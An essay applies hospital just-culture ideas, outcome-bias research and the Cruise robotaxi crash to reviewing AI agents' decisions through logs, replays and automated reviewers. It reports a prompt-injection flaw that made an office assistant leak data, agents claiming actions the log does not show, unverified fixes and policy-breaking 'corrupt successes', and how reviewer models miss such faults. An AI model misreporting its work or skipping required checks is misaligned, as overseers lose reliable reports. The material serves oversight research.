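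Hospital survey results on just culture are discouraging. *An assessment of the impact of just culture on quality and safety* (Edwards, 2018) compared survey answers from 270 American hospitals with quality ratings and a national survey of hospital staff. The vast majority of the hospitals had adopted just culture, but they reported no improvement in how punitively they responded to error. According to Physician's Weekly, only 45% of staff felt that their hospital responded to errors without punishment, and managers' ratings were about 20% higher than their staff's. Self-reporting was among the three main ways of finding cases to review at just 25 of the hospitals (9%), and even in that group Edwards found no link with just culture.

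Edwards' study can't show that just culture fails, because it had no random assignment and nearly every hospital had adopted the policy, leaving few for comparison. Adopting the policy may also mean very little in practice. ECRI describes organisations that hastily assure ECRI's staff they have a just culture, while their personnel policies still treat every knowing violation as reckless. So Edwards' result is better evidence that announcing the policy changes little than that practising it changes little. This defence has limits, though, because anyone can explain away a hospital's disappointing results by saying it never really adopted the approach.

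Individual hospitals have reported both success and failure. AHRQ's *Using Just Culture To Improve Hospital SOPS Results* (2016), an event run by the US agency behind the staff survey, presented just-culture programmes that had raised scores on non-punitive response. The organisers chose those programmes because they had worked, so the results don't show how often such programmes work. *Rooting an Error Review Process in Just Culture* (Neiswender, Figueroa-Altmann and colleagues, 2022) describes nurses' scores at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia that lagged through years of attempts to improve them. 24x7 Magazine reports a newer analysis of several industries, which found that blame-focused workplaces suppress reporting. Staff of ECRI and The Just Culture Company wrote that analysis, and both organisations have an interest in the answer.

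People also stay quiet for reasons other than fear. The hosts of The Safety of Work, a podcast about safety research, point out that staff may not know what to report, how to report it, or whether anyone will act on it. A company could treat its staff fairly and still get no reports because the form is too confusing.

### Who draws the line?

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, thinks the three classes are less simple than they look. In *A Just Culture in Your Organization*, a chapter of his book, he compares using them to matching symptoms to a disease. Whether an act counts as an error or as recklessness depends on what the reviewer assumes about someone else's intentions and awareness, so whoever has the authority to classify the act has a good deal of power. In *Retributive and Restorative Just Cultures*, from a later edition, he calls the graded responses "different shades of retribution".

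Marx's experience supports part of this. When his firm asks hospital staff about a lapse in hand washing, their views of the right response differ radically depending on whether the scenario describes a doctor or a nurse. He also accepts that the line between at-risk and reckless behaviour moves. Hospitals first treated skipping the final pause before surgery as reckless, but as more teams skipped it and nobody objected, hospitals moved back towards treating the omission as merely at-risk.

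His reply is that an organisation has to draw the line openly, teach people the risk, and then act on it every time, even when the offender is a senior surgeon. ECRI relies on signs that other people can check, such as whether colleagues take the same shortcut and whether it mainly served the patient or the person taking it. Under either approach, reviewers still have to guess what someone knew. But a manager who refuses to classify conduct must still decide whether the drunk nurse works tomorrow, and without an explicit standard is likely to decide by the size of the injury. Dekker's objection therefore seems to count more against using the classes to punish people than against using them to find out what needs fixing.

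### What carries over to an AI agent

The four questions apply to an AI agent almost unchanged. A reviewer can ask what the agent did, what it normally does in such cases, what its instructions required, and why this case went as it did. The protection for people who report also applies, since the engineers and operators who work with the agent will see most of its near misses. They may report few of them if each report leads to their team losing a useful tool.

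Intention is much harder to judge. An agent may write down a reason for skipping a check, but a reviewer can't assume that this reason produced the action. Instead of asking whether the agent knowingly disregarded the risk, reviewers need to ask about things that are easier to observe, namely whether a warning was in front of the agent when it acted and whether it acts the same way when someone replays the decision. If the answer to both is yes, a restriction is justified regardless of what is going on inside the system.

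The substitution test goes wrong in a different way if the peer is another copy of the same agent. A copy with the same model and instructions would nearly always have done the same thing, so the test would excuse every fault the copies share. The peer should instead be a competent engineer, for example, or an agent built on a different model. Shared faults also affect which agents should be restricted. Demoting only the copy that caused an outage makes little sense if many other copies are running and would make the same choice.

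Amazon made a kind of substitution argument when it blamed the Kiro outage on a misconfigured access role. That may be a good reason to fix the role, but it doesn't show whether a competent engineer with the same access would have done what Kiro reportedly did.

The three responses apply to AI agents to different degrees. Discipline corresponds roughly to demotion. Coaching might mean rewriting the agent's instructions or retraining it, though a learning agent could learn to hide its errors instead. Consolation has no clear counterpart. Hospitals console a nurse partly so that she can keep working and reporting errors, and nobody has shown that an agent needs this after an honest slip. The other half of the response to human error, redesigning the system, applies fully to agents and is often easier with software. For example, a company can set its deployment tool to block any change that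 hasn't passed the checks, which protects the site from mistakes by both agents and engineers.

### The Cruise robotaxi crash

On 2 October 2023 a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her along the street. A robotaxi isn't an agent that calls software tools, but Cruise had given it wide freedom to act without a person's approval, and the public record is unusually full. Cruise (2024) released a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, along with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Neither is neutral. As the legal scholar Smith (2024) notes, the law firm's clients included both Cruise and General Motors, and the report says nothing about General Motors' internal discussions. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, an independent re-reading by an engineer at Carnegie Mellon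 University, pieces together this sequence from the two documents:

| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian steps into the crosswalk against the signal; the Cruise car, on green, is accelerating towards it at about 5.5 mph |
| −2.9 | She has crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the next one, where a human-driven Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | The collision throws her into the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it |
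| −0.25 | The Cruise car sends its first commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph and runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with her underneath |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car, which is still moving |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet |

Three decisions need separate verdicts: how the car drove before it hit her, what it did next, and what Cruise told its regulators.

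For the first impact, the result of the substitution test depends on the peer chosen. Exponent compared the car with a reasonable human driver, who would probably not have avoided the collision either. Koopman points out that a computer should react faster. By his reading of Exponent's own calculations, the car would have missed the pedestrian if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. That is hard to reconcile with Exponent's suggestion, in its summary, that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. Koopman also complains that Exponent keeps switching its standard of comparison between a highly skilled robot, a naïve one and an ordinary human driver, depending on which makes the car look reasonable.

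Koopman knew the outcome, so some of the warning signs he lists may look clearer than they were. Cruise's staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such a collision unrealistic. But one of his criticisms would apply equally if the pedestrian had reached the other side safely. The car more than doubled its speed while she was crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. Koopman considers this inconsistent with California's rule on approaching pedestrians in a crosswalk.

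The second decision is easier to judge. Exponent agreed that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without looking. The car's software misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over rather than stay put. The car was already in the outermost lane, but a map error kept the software from detecting this. Exponent found no hardware failure or software malfunction that could have contributed, so the car was operating as designed.

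If the three classes apply to anyone here, they apply to the designers. Their decision to let the car move by itself after a collision looks like at-risk behaviour, because it had a visible benefit and a risk they didn't see. Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged that decision. He favours a narrow cut in autonomy that would make the car wait for remote staff before moving again. The staff connected within five seconds, so the wait would have been short.

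Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) lists 950 affected cars and says 100% of them had the defect. Cruise wrote a software update and said that, with it, the car in the crash would have stayed where it was. By Cruise's count, this was also the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving, so a rule based on injury rates might not have restricted the fleet. Cruise's chief executive reasoned in much the same way, calling the crash an extremely rare event and keeping the cars on the road. Cruise didn't pause its whole driverless fleet until 26 October. A temporary pause on the first night would have allowed for the possibility that the other cars had the same fault, without assuming that they did.

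California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, had already suspended Cruise's permit to carry the public on 24 October. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) based this on the pullover and on Cruise's failure to disclose it. The DMV did not fault Cruise for the first impact. In a second order the same day, California DMV (2023) also suspended the permit for driverless testing. The car in the crash hadn't been operating under that permit, but the department was concerned that the test cars might behave the same way. It stopped them until it could determine whether they were safe, which is close to a temporary hold on all the copies. The suspensions had no set duration (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023), and Cruise could end them only by showing that it had corrected the problems.

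People made the third decision, and the main dispute about it was over their intention. By the morning after the crash, more than 100 Cruise employees had heard about the dragging. The DMV maintains that the video it saw at that day's meeting ended with the car's first stop, and that nobody mentioned the rest. Cruise's staff told Quinn Emanuel that they had played the full video, or tried to, over a bad internet connection, and had waited for questions that nobody asked. NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, did receive the full video that day. But its *Consent Order* records that Cruise left the dragging out of its written reports one day and ten days after the crash, an omission that cost the company $1.5 million.

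Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but found that the evidence didn't establish an intention to mislead them. Ten months later, Cruise accepted a criminal charge of giving the federal regulator a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. Cruise paid a $500,000 fine under an agreement that postponed prosecution. Both accounts were given under pressure, since the law firm was reporting to the company that had hired it, and a company facing prosecution has reasons to settle. The question Dekker warns about had no agreed answer, even with 205,000 documents and 88 interviewees.

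The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides, quotes a rule in its *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) under which leaving out an essential fact can count as misleading the commission, even if nobody meant to mislead it. The commission counted 15 days between Cruise's first phone call and its full account. Claims Journal (2024) reports that Cruise agreed to pay the maximum of $7,500 for each day, or $112,500 in all. A company that runs AI agents could impose a similar duty on its staff and suppliers, with protection for anyone who reports an incident promptly and in full, and a fixed penalty for leaving out what the agent did.

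## Judging the decision on what the agent knew

Investigators of the Cruise crash had 205,000 documents and still couldn't settle what the company's staff had intended. Someone reviewing an AI agent can't settle intentions either, but can usually find out what information the agent had, because software can save nearly everything the agent read and did. To judge a decision on that information, a reviewer can work in this order:

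1. Save the decision record.
2. Cut the record off just before the decision, which removes the result and everything else that came later.
3. Score the decision on a fixed set of questions.
4. Compare the expected values of the options the agent had.
5. Reveal the result, and log any change of score with the reason for it.

### Saving the decision record

A log entry that an agent deployed a change at 14:05 doesn't show whether the agent had read the test results. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator would need. The activity log should hold the agent's instructions, every file or web page it read, its written reasoning and its actions. Investigators also need the exact model version, a history of recent changes, and settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choice is. For each tool, they need to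 know what access the agent had, the tool's state before and after use, and any errors it returned.

The scaffolding, the code that passes text between the model and its tools, needs its own log. An agent may fail to fix a bug because the scaffolding left out some of the error messages.

Without such a record, outsiders struggle to work out what an agent knew. For example, researchers found a flaw, EchoLeak, that let a malicious email make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Copilot may have mistaken the email's hidden instructions for the user's, or it may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Ezell and colleagues couldn't tell which from the public information.

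*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) points out that an agent's intent often appears in its written reasoning before it acts. But the stated reason may not be the real one, so the reasoning is better evidence of what the agent had noticed than of why it acted. For example, if the reasoning mentions a failed test, the agent had read the test results.

Records also expire. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and it stored nothing under its agreements with some customers. A company that reviews its agents every quarter therefore needs to keep its own copy.

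### Removing the result

Baron and Hershey distinguish between information that only the decision-maker has, information that the decision-maker and the judge share, and information that only the judge has. A fair review gives the reviewer everything the agent knew and leaves out whatever the agent couldn't have known. That means leaving out the incident ticket, the worried messages from colleagues and the next day's repair, as well as the outage itself.

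*SWE-Trail* (2026) applies this approach to two attempts by coding agents at the same problem, one successful and one not. A model is first given both outcomes and finds the earliest point where the attempts diverged meaningfully. In a separate step, the model judges each attempt using only what came before that point, without being shown which one succeeded or the result of the first step. A company could similarly have someone who knows about the outage pick the decision and trim the record, then have a colleague who doesn't know about it score the decision.

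Forensic laboratories use a similar method, called linear sequential unmasking. *Biased and Biasing* explains that examiners start with the evidence and learn about the suspect later. The FBI moved towards this method after wrongly identifying a man named Mayfield, an error that investigators attributed partly to circular reasoning. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded version that puts the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information first. Someone reviewing an AI agent's decision this way would start with the instructions, permissions and tool outputs, then read the agent's own explanation, and learn the result last.

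*Decision-making at the crime scene* recommends that investigators record what they learn before and during an examination, but says it is unclear how they could apply the expanded method at a real crime scene. It's easier to give a reviewer a log that stops at the agent's decision than to keep a detective from hearing about a murder. In a small company, though, everyone may know that the site went down, so the reviewer may have to come from another team.

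### Scoring the choice

The reviewer gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each of six questions:

| Question | What earns full marks in a deployment |
|---|---|
| Did the agent gather cheap information? | It ran the checks and read the results |
| Did it consider alternatives? | It compared deploying now with waiting for approval |
| Did it estimate the risk sensibly? | Its estimate fits the history of similar changes |
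| Could it undo the step? | It had the previous version ready to restore |
| Did it have authority? | Its instructions and its permissions both allowed the step |
| Did it ask a person if it should have? | It asked, or nothing unusual called for asking |

A zero for authority needs attention whatever the total score, because a careful, reversible step can still be one the agent had no right to take.

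The reviewer then compares the options' expected values. Tomasik (2013), in *Should We Base Moral Judgments on Intentions or Outcomes?*, recommends asking whether someone chose the option that had the highest expected value beforehand, particularly when the judge already knows a lot about the odds or there is little room for trial and error. In other cases, he thinks results can be the better guide. Judging by expected value suits a company that has deployed software thousands of times, because it knows the odds fairly well and its outages are expensive.

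In the running example, running the checks and deploying is worth 3 units and waiting for approval is worth 1.5. The reviewer doesn't need an exact figure for the risk. If the chance of an outage after a checked deployment is p, deploying beats waiting when

5 − 100p > 1.5

which holds for any p below 3.5%. Two reviewers who put the risk at 1% and 3% can therefore agree that the agent chose well.

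The same sums help to show when the agent should have asked. If an outage costs C units, deploying and waiting are equally good when

5 − 0.02C = 2 − 0.005C

which gives C = 200. On the busiest day of the year an outage might cost 300 units, making a checked deployment worth −1 and waiting worth +0.5. An agent that deploys on that day without asking has made a poor decision, even if the site stays up.

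### Two deployments, scored twice

Suppose an agent updates the website's checkout page. It runs the checks, which pass, considers waiting for approval, makes sure it can restore the old version, and deploys without writing down an estimate of the risk. The site goes down because of a fault that the checks couldn't have caught because it appears only under heavy traffic.

A second agent makes a similar change on another day. Its instructions require the checks, but it skips them to save time. It mentions the option of waiting for approval without weighing it, and the site stays up. Here are invented scores from a reviewer who is open to outcome bias:

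| Question | Outage: first score | Outage: after the reveal | No outage: first score | No outage: after the reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap information | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternatives | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Risk estimate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Undoing the step | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Authority | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Asking a person | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **11** | **9** | **3** | **5** |

Learning the results led the reviewer to narrow the gap between the agents' scores from 8 points to 4. The reviewer's logged reasons are that checkout changes are obviously risky and that the second change was minor. Neither reason is based on new information that the agent had or could easily have found, so the first scores should stand.

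A change is justified if, for example, the incident report quotes a warning from the test results that the reviewer had overlooked. The reviewer should then lower the score for information by the same amount as if the site had stayed up.

The company should keep the questions, the scores and the reasons with the rest of the log. If a reviewer's scores usually fall after outages and rise after clean deployments, the overseer can use that pattern to measure the reviewer's bias.

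### Which remedies work?

Asking reviewers to concentrate on the process doesn't stop the outcome from influencing their scores. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 Dutch supervisors of trainee doctors reviewed six diagnostic decisions. The versions of each case differed only in the final sentence, which gave the outcome. On a ten-point scale where 5 or below means insufficient, the average score was 6.26 after a good outcome and 5.25 after a bad one, even though most of the supervisors' written feedback was about the process.

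Withholding the result works only if reviewers can't guess it. Some courts could split a trial so that jurors decide whether the defendant was negligent before they hear about the injury. Conklin (2022), in *I Knew It All Along*, reports mixed results from experiments on this, and suggests that jurors infer from the existence of a trial that somebody was hurt. Reviewers who see only outages will make the same kind of inference, so the company should include plenty of routine deployments among the cases they review. The company also has to hide the results rather than rely on reviewers to avoid them, because the employers whom Brownback and Kuhn studied didn't avoid information about luck when they could.

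Telling reviewers to use the result for one purpose and ignore it for another is risky. *Psychological Issues in Civil Trials* (2021) describes an experiment in which mock jurors let the severity of an injury affect their verdict on liability, when it should have affected only the damages. It would be safer if the person who adds up the cost of an outage didn't also score the agent's decision.

Warning people about bias does not always reduce it. Conklin describes unsuccessful attempts to reduce hindsight bias in jurors by warning them that hindsight is always 20/20 or telling them not to use it. *Debiasing the Outcome Effect* (2002), an experiment on how people evaluate auditors, found that a simple warning had only a weak effect. Stronger instructions, which stressed either that using the outcome is irrational or that the evaluation is serious, reduced the bias significantly.

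Conklin suspected that the warnings often came too late, and gave one to half of 132 people before they read about a case. Those who got the warning estimated, on average, that the harm had been 41.9% likely, compared with 56.0% for those who didn't. But everyone in the experiment knew the outcome, so the warning may have made people more accurate or merely more lenient. *The mitigation of hindsight bias in judges' evaluation of auditor decisions* (1997) included a comparison group of judges who hadn't learned the outcome. One method brought the other judges' ratings back to about that group's level. According to Conklin, asking judges in that study to imagine alternative outcomes made no difference.

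Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, compared several remedies in ten experiments with 2,043 people. In their main story, a farmer spends money on her workers' kitchens instead of flood barriers. Either the river stays low, or a flood kills a worker and his two children. The table gives the effect of the bad ending on people's judgements, as an effect size d:

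| Remedy | Blame | Punishment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 1.18 |
| Estimate the risk before learning the ending | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Judge two identical farmers with different endings side by side | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Read both possible endings, then learn which happened | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Hear an expert put the chance of a flood at 5% | 0.38 | 0.63 |

Estimating the risk first helped so little that the difference could be chance. A reviewer who makes an unbiased judgement before seeing the result may therefore still make a biased one afterwards, so revealing the result last protects the agent only if the first score is the one used.

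Stating the odds worked best for judgements of the farmer's negligence, which no longer differed significantly between the endings. A company can often get the odds from its own history and tell the reviewer, for example, that 2 in 100 checked deployments cause an outage. But the ending still substantially affected punishment, so whoever decides on a demotion may need more protection from the result's influence than whoever scores the decision.

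Comparing cases side by side has also produced the opposite result. In *Overcoming the outcome bias* (2016), Sezer, Zhang and colleagues had people judge someone with fair intentions whose actions turned out badly and someone with selfish intentions whose actions turned out well. People gave the outcomes more weight when they judged the two together than when they judged them separately. Drawing people's attention to the intentions before they learned the outcomes reduced the outcome bias.

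Francesca Gino, one of the paper's co-authors, has been accused of falsifying data in other papers, which Gino denies. On Many Co-Authors, a website about the data behind Gino's papers, Ting Zhang states that Zhang and Ovul Sezer collected and analysed all the data for this one, and the third co-author, Max Bazerman, attests to the same. The site's organisers haven't vetted these statements, and the site doesn't show whether the data are available. The known accusations are therefore no reason to discard the paper, but building a procedure on it alone would be unwise.

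The two findings are compatible. The farmers made the same decision, so anyone comparing them could see that they differed only in luck. Sezer and colleagues' pairs differed in both intention and outcome, and the outcome may have been easier to compare. Two real deployments are more like Sezer and colleagues' pairs, so reviewers should normally score each deployment separately.

### Restarting the agent from the saved state

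Because the agent is software, the company can run the substitution test instead of imagining what a peer would have done. It restores the decision record in an isolated copy of the system, restarts the agent just before the decision, and repeats this many times. It does the same with other competent agents and counts how often each agent makes each choice.

If the agent skips the checks in 90 of 100 restarts, while agents built on two other models skip them in 2 and 5, it has a bad habit that the others don't share. If it skips them in only 3 restarts, the reviewer has caught a rare slip, though at that rate about 15 of every 500 deployments would still go unchecked. If all three agents skip them most of the time, the instructions may be at fault.

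The count has to be large enough to reveal rare behaviour. At the 95% confidence level, the true skip rate could still be as high as 14% after twenty restarts without a skip, and 3% after a hundred.

Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, ran a similar test on AgentClinic, a benchmark in which an AI agent plays a doctor, questions a simulated patient, orders tests and gives a diagnosis. For each model they chose 20 scenarios that it sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, and took 10 runs of each. They restored each run up to the final diagnosis, then had the same model make that diagnosis ten more times:

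| Model | Runs where all ten new diagnoses were right or all were wrong | Runs where 3 to 7 were right |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 28% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking | 61% | 17% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 95% | 3% |

For the first three models, the recorded steps often didn't determine the result. Given the same interview and test results, a model could diagnose correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. Even a predictor that knew each run's exact odds of success would rank a successful run above a failed one only 89% to 95% of the time. So a single bad choice by one of these models is weak evidence of what it usually does.

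By the time GPT-5.6-Terra had finished the interview, its diagnosis was almost settled. Its overall results still varied between runs of the same scenario, so most of that variation must have come from earlier steps, such as which questions it asked. A reviewer should therefore restart an agent from several points in the run. If the agent has already written that it will skip the checks, it will probably skip them in nearly every restart from that point, and the reviewer will learn little about how it came to that plan.

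Ten repeats also make a result look more certain than it is. A model with a 95% chance of being right will get all ten right about 60% of the time. AgentClinic leaves out the luck that follows a choice, because a diagnosis is right or wrong as soon as the agent gives it, whereas luck can still affect whether a deployment brings the site down.

Replay has one advantage over reading the log, because a restarted copy has the knowledge the model learned in training, which no log of its actions contains. When Gill and colleagues stopped three of the models from ordering tests, they found a confirmed drop in success in only 17% to 38% of the scenarios. The models could often reach a diagnosis from the medical knowledge they had learned in training.

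### The limits of replay

A replay rarely reproduces the original run exactly. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes two runs of one coding agent at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove chance from the choice of words. Their reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens (words or parts of words), then diverged, and only one run fixed the bug. So a single replay that makes a different choice doesn't show that the original choice was unusual.

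The agent's environment is harder to restore than the agent itself. The live website has changed since the decision, so the replay has to use saved responses from the tools. If another agent asks for a file that the original never opened, there may be no saved response. Agents that investigate more thoroughly will run into this problem most often, and the test may make them look worse than they are.

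Agents built on different models can still share a fault, perhaps because they learned from similar text. An engineer can serve as an extra peer, but is too slow to repeat the exercise a hundred times. Common conduct can also be unsound, as it was when doctors didn't routinely wash their hands. Even if 80% of agents skip the checks, the expected value of skipping is still 3 units lower than that of running them, and the reviewer should rely on the expected values rather than on what most agents do.

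### A good choice on bad information

Suppose an agent deploys code after reading a report that all the checks have passed. The date at the top shows that the report covers yesterday's version of the code, but the agent didn't read the date. Deploying would have been right if the report had been current.

The reviewer should judge both the agent's decision to rely on the report and its subsequent decision to deploy. In the legal definitions that Kneer and Skoczeń use, a reckless person is aware of a substantial risk and takes it anyway, while a negligent person should have been aware of it. The agent's mistake looks like negligence, but Peters explains in *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* that people judge negligence more harshly once they know about the harm. The reviewer therefore needs a way to decide, without using the result, what the agent should have checked.

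One way is to ask whether checking was worth its cost beforehand. In the running example, running the checks costs 1 unit and lowers the chance of an outage from 6% to 2%, which saves 4 units on average. Finding out that a report is out of date is therefore worth 3 units. If q is the chance that a report is out of date and c is the cost of reading its date, reading the date is worthwhile when

3q > c

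If reading the date takes 0.03 units, the agent should read it as long as more than one report in a hundred is out of date. Rerunning the checks every time without reading the date is worthwhile only if 4q > 1, meaning that more than one report in four is out of date. So the agent should lose its points for gathering information, but it would deserve them if the report had carried the right date and been wrong because of a fault in the test server.

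Hindsight can distort this calculation too. Once the reviewer knows which report was out of date, checking that one seems to take almost no effort. But if the agent relied on 40 files that all looked equally trustworthy, checking every one would have taken 1.2 units, at 0.03 units each. To judge the agent fairly, the reviewer has to ask whether it should have checked them all.

The reviewer must also check whether the agent could have seen the date. If the scaffolding removed the top line of the file before passing it to the model, the agent should keep its points, and the engineers need to fix the scaffolding.

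## How well reviews of agent logs detect bad decisions that ended well

People rarely investigate bad decisions that ended well. To find them, someone has to read the logs of successful runs, and there are usually too many for people to read. If reading one log carefully takes ten minutes, reading the logs of 500 deployments takes about 83 hours. Some logs are also very long. *AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent took 100 steps on a one-line fix and spent the last 57 rereading the same directories after the tests had passed.

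A company can give most of this reading to software. A rule checker is an ordinary program that tests the log against fixed conditions, such as whether the checks ran before the deployment. An AI reviewer is a language model that reads and grades the log, so it can also handle questions that are hard to turn into a rule, such as whether the agent seriously considered waiting for approval. An AI reviewer is also fairly cheap to run. In *ClawTrack* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a language model that graded every step of the agents' work read only about 21% as much text as the agents had.

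AI reviewers can be misled by a plausible answer, though. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) describes a case in which two leading models scored an agent's answer at 0.85 or higher, although the agent had never retrieved the document the answer depended on. Flynt's rule checker detected the missing retrieval and scored the answer 0. But a rule checker requires someone to specify beforehand what evidence the agent must look at and what it may use.

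### A support desk with planted faults

To measure how well a reviewer detects bad decisions, you need to know already which decisions were bad. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted the faults so that they were known in advance. The agent handles refund requests at a simulated support desk. It should verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy, confirm that the order is eligible, refund the exact amount and reply. If the order isn't eligible, it should pass the case on. The simulated payment system, like a real one, will pay out even if the agent never confirmed eligibility.

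A fixed script that follows this procedure without error produced 100 clean runs. Mohammadi then altered one step at a time to make 300 faulty runs, 50 for each of six kinds of fault. The labels are exact because nobody had to judge the runs.

The main reviewer was a language model with 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. It reviewed the runs in two ways. In the first, it received only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. In the second, it received every step, with instructions to check each one.

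| Planted fault | Does the reply change? | Flagged from the reply alone | Flagged when checking each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong lookup, invented product code, skipped eligibility check or wrong refund amount | No | 34% to 76%, depending on the fault | 100% |
| Stopping early | Yes | 100% | 96% |
| Inventing a promise to the customer | Yes | 50% | 18% |
| None (clean runs) | – | 33% | 0% |

The reply is the same whether or not the agent checked eligibility, so a reviewer who sees only the reply can't detect a skipped check. Yet the reviewer flagged up to 76% of the faults in the first row. This share, called recall, could by itself make the reviewer seem fairly good.

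In fact the reviewer flagged certain kinds of reply whether or not the decision behind them was sound. It flagged 13 of the 17 full-price refunds that the script had handled perfectly, but none of the 50 requests that the script had correctly refused because the return window had closed, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else. An agent can skip the eligibility check before a refund only if it makes a refund, so flagging most refunds made the reviewer seem good at catching that fault. In the same way, a reviewer that flags nearly every change to a checkout page will flag most of the careless ones, even if it can't tell them from the careful ones.

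Mohammadi therefore compared each faulty run with the clean run it came from:

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

On faults that leave the reply unchanged, the reviewer that read only the reply scored 0, and the reviewer that checked the steps scored 1, the maximum. The comparison also showed that a smaller model with 99% recall had flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every clean one.

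The step-checking reviewer raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs, but with so few runs its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6% (the upper end of the 95% confidence interval). At that rate, if 5% of real runs are faulty, almost half of the runs it flags would be clean.

The reviewer's main weakness was that it missed invented promises. Mohammadi added one of four made-up sentences to otherwise correct replies. The reviewer flagged the sentence that apologized and offered a voucher in all 8 runs, but it flagged the other three sentences only once in 42 runs. One reply included the claim that the agent had cancelled a subscription that appears nowhere in the log. The reviewer judged all six steps correct and passed the run with a stated confidence of 92%. Taking a majority vote of three reviews tripled the cost without helping, because the reviews mostly missed the same faults.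 An overseer probably needs to check the final message against the log separately, although Mohammadi didn't test this.

The reviewer also did worse on faults that nobody had planted. When the same model ran the support desk itself, the only problems automatic checks found were early stops, in 13 of 60 runs. The step-checking reviewer caught 6 of those 13, compared with 44 of the 50 planted early stops in the same round of tests. In the seven it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then stopped, replying as though the matter was settled. Mohammadi hadn't planted any faults like that. Tests with planted faults can therefore overstate how well a reviewer will do on real ones.

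The rule checker caught every fault of four kinds but none of the other two. Mohammadi added a rule requiring the agent to use its tools in a set order, and this rule caught all 50 wrong lookups without flagging a clean run. But it flagged 27 of the 47 real runs that had passed the automatic checks, probably because a real agent can do the job properly in a different order from the script.

### Weak work that passes the tests

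Sahoo and colleagues looked for lucky successes in unaltered runs. They had agents built on eight models fix real bugs in open-source software. A fix counted as successful if it passed the project's tests. Of 1,136 successful runs, they classed 10.7% as "lucky passes". The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 77.3% of its runs, but 18.7% of those successes were lucky passes.

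A program rates each run in four stages:

1. It labels every step as exploring, changing the code, verifying or housekeeping.
2. It merges several other successful runs of the same task into a map of routes that worked.
3. It gives the run up to 65 points for resembling the map, 25 for orderly progress without backtracking or blind retries, and 10 for passing the tests.
4. It classes a successful run with fewer than 47 points as a lucky pass.

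The score therefore measures how tidy and conventional a run was, which isn't the same as whether the agent made good decisions. The lucky passes fall into five groups:

| What happened | Lucky passes | With no verification at all |
|---|---|---|
| Quick fix, never verified | 19 | 19 |
| Repeated attempts until one worked | 42 | 17 |
| Partial fix that the tests didn't catch | 41 | 18 |
| Long, unfocused exploration | 5 | 1 |
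| Valid but unusual approach | 15 | 2 |

Sahoo and colleagues accept that the last group's low scores partly reflect gaps in the map. Leaving that group out lowers the rate from 10.7% to 9.4%. The clearest bad decisions are in the 57 runs, 5% of all successful runs, where the agent verified nothing. There may be more such runs, because the count leaves out any that scored 47 or above.

An untidy log can make good decisions look bad. In one lucky pass, an agent built on GPT-5.2-Codex searched the wrong directory, found the right one, made a correct edit and then tested it, including on some unusual cases. The program classed two-thirds of its steps as waste. Wasted steps can make an agent expensive to run, but they're hardly a reason to stop it from deploying software. On another task, Claude Opus 4.6 made a fix in four steps and never tested it, which looks more efficient but is a worse decision.

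Some of the records also look unreliable. In two of the successful runs the paper describes, the agent never edited the source code, and in one it only wrote a script to reproduce the bug. It's hard to see how either agent could have fixed anything, so perhaps the logs are incomplete or the tests would have passed anyway.

### Completed tasks that broke procedure

It's easier to define a bad decision when the agent has a written procedure to follow. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, tested agents built on three models as customer-service staff for a simulated airline and a simulated shop. They had a language model check the transcripts for six kinds of violation, such as the agent breaking a policy, misstating one or claiming to have done something it hadn't. They call a completed task with at least one violation a "corrupt success".

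| Agent's model | Setting | Tasks completed | Completed without a violation | Corrupt share of completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Shop | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Shop | 61% | 27% | 56% |
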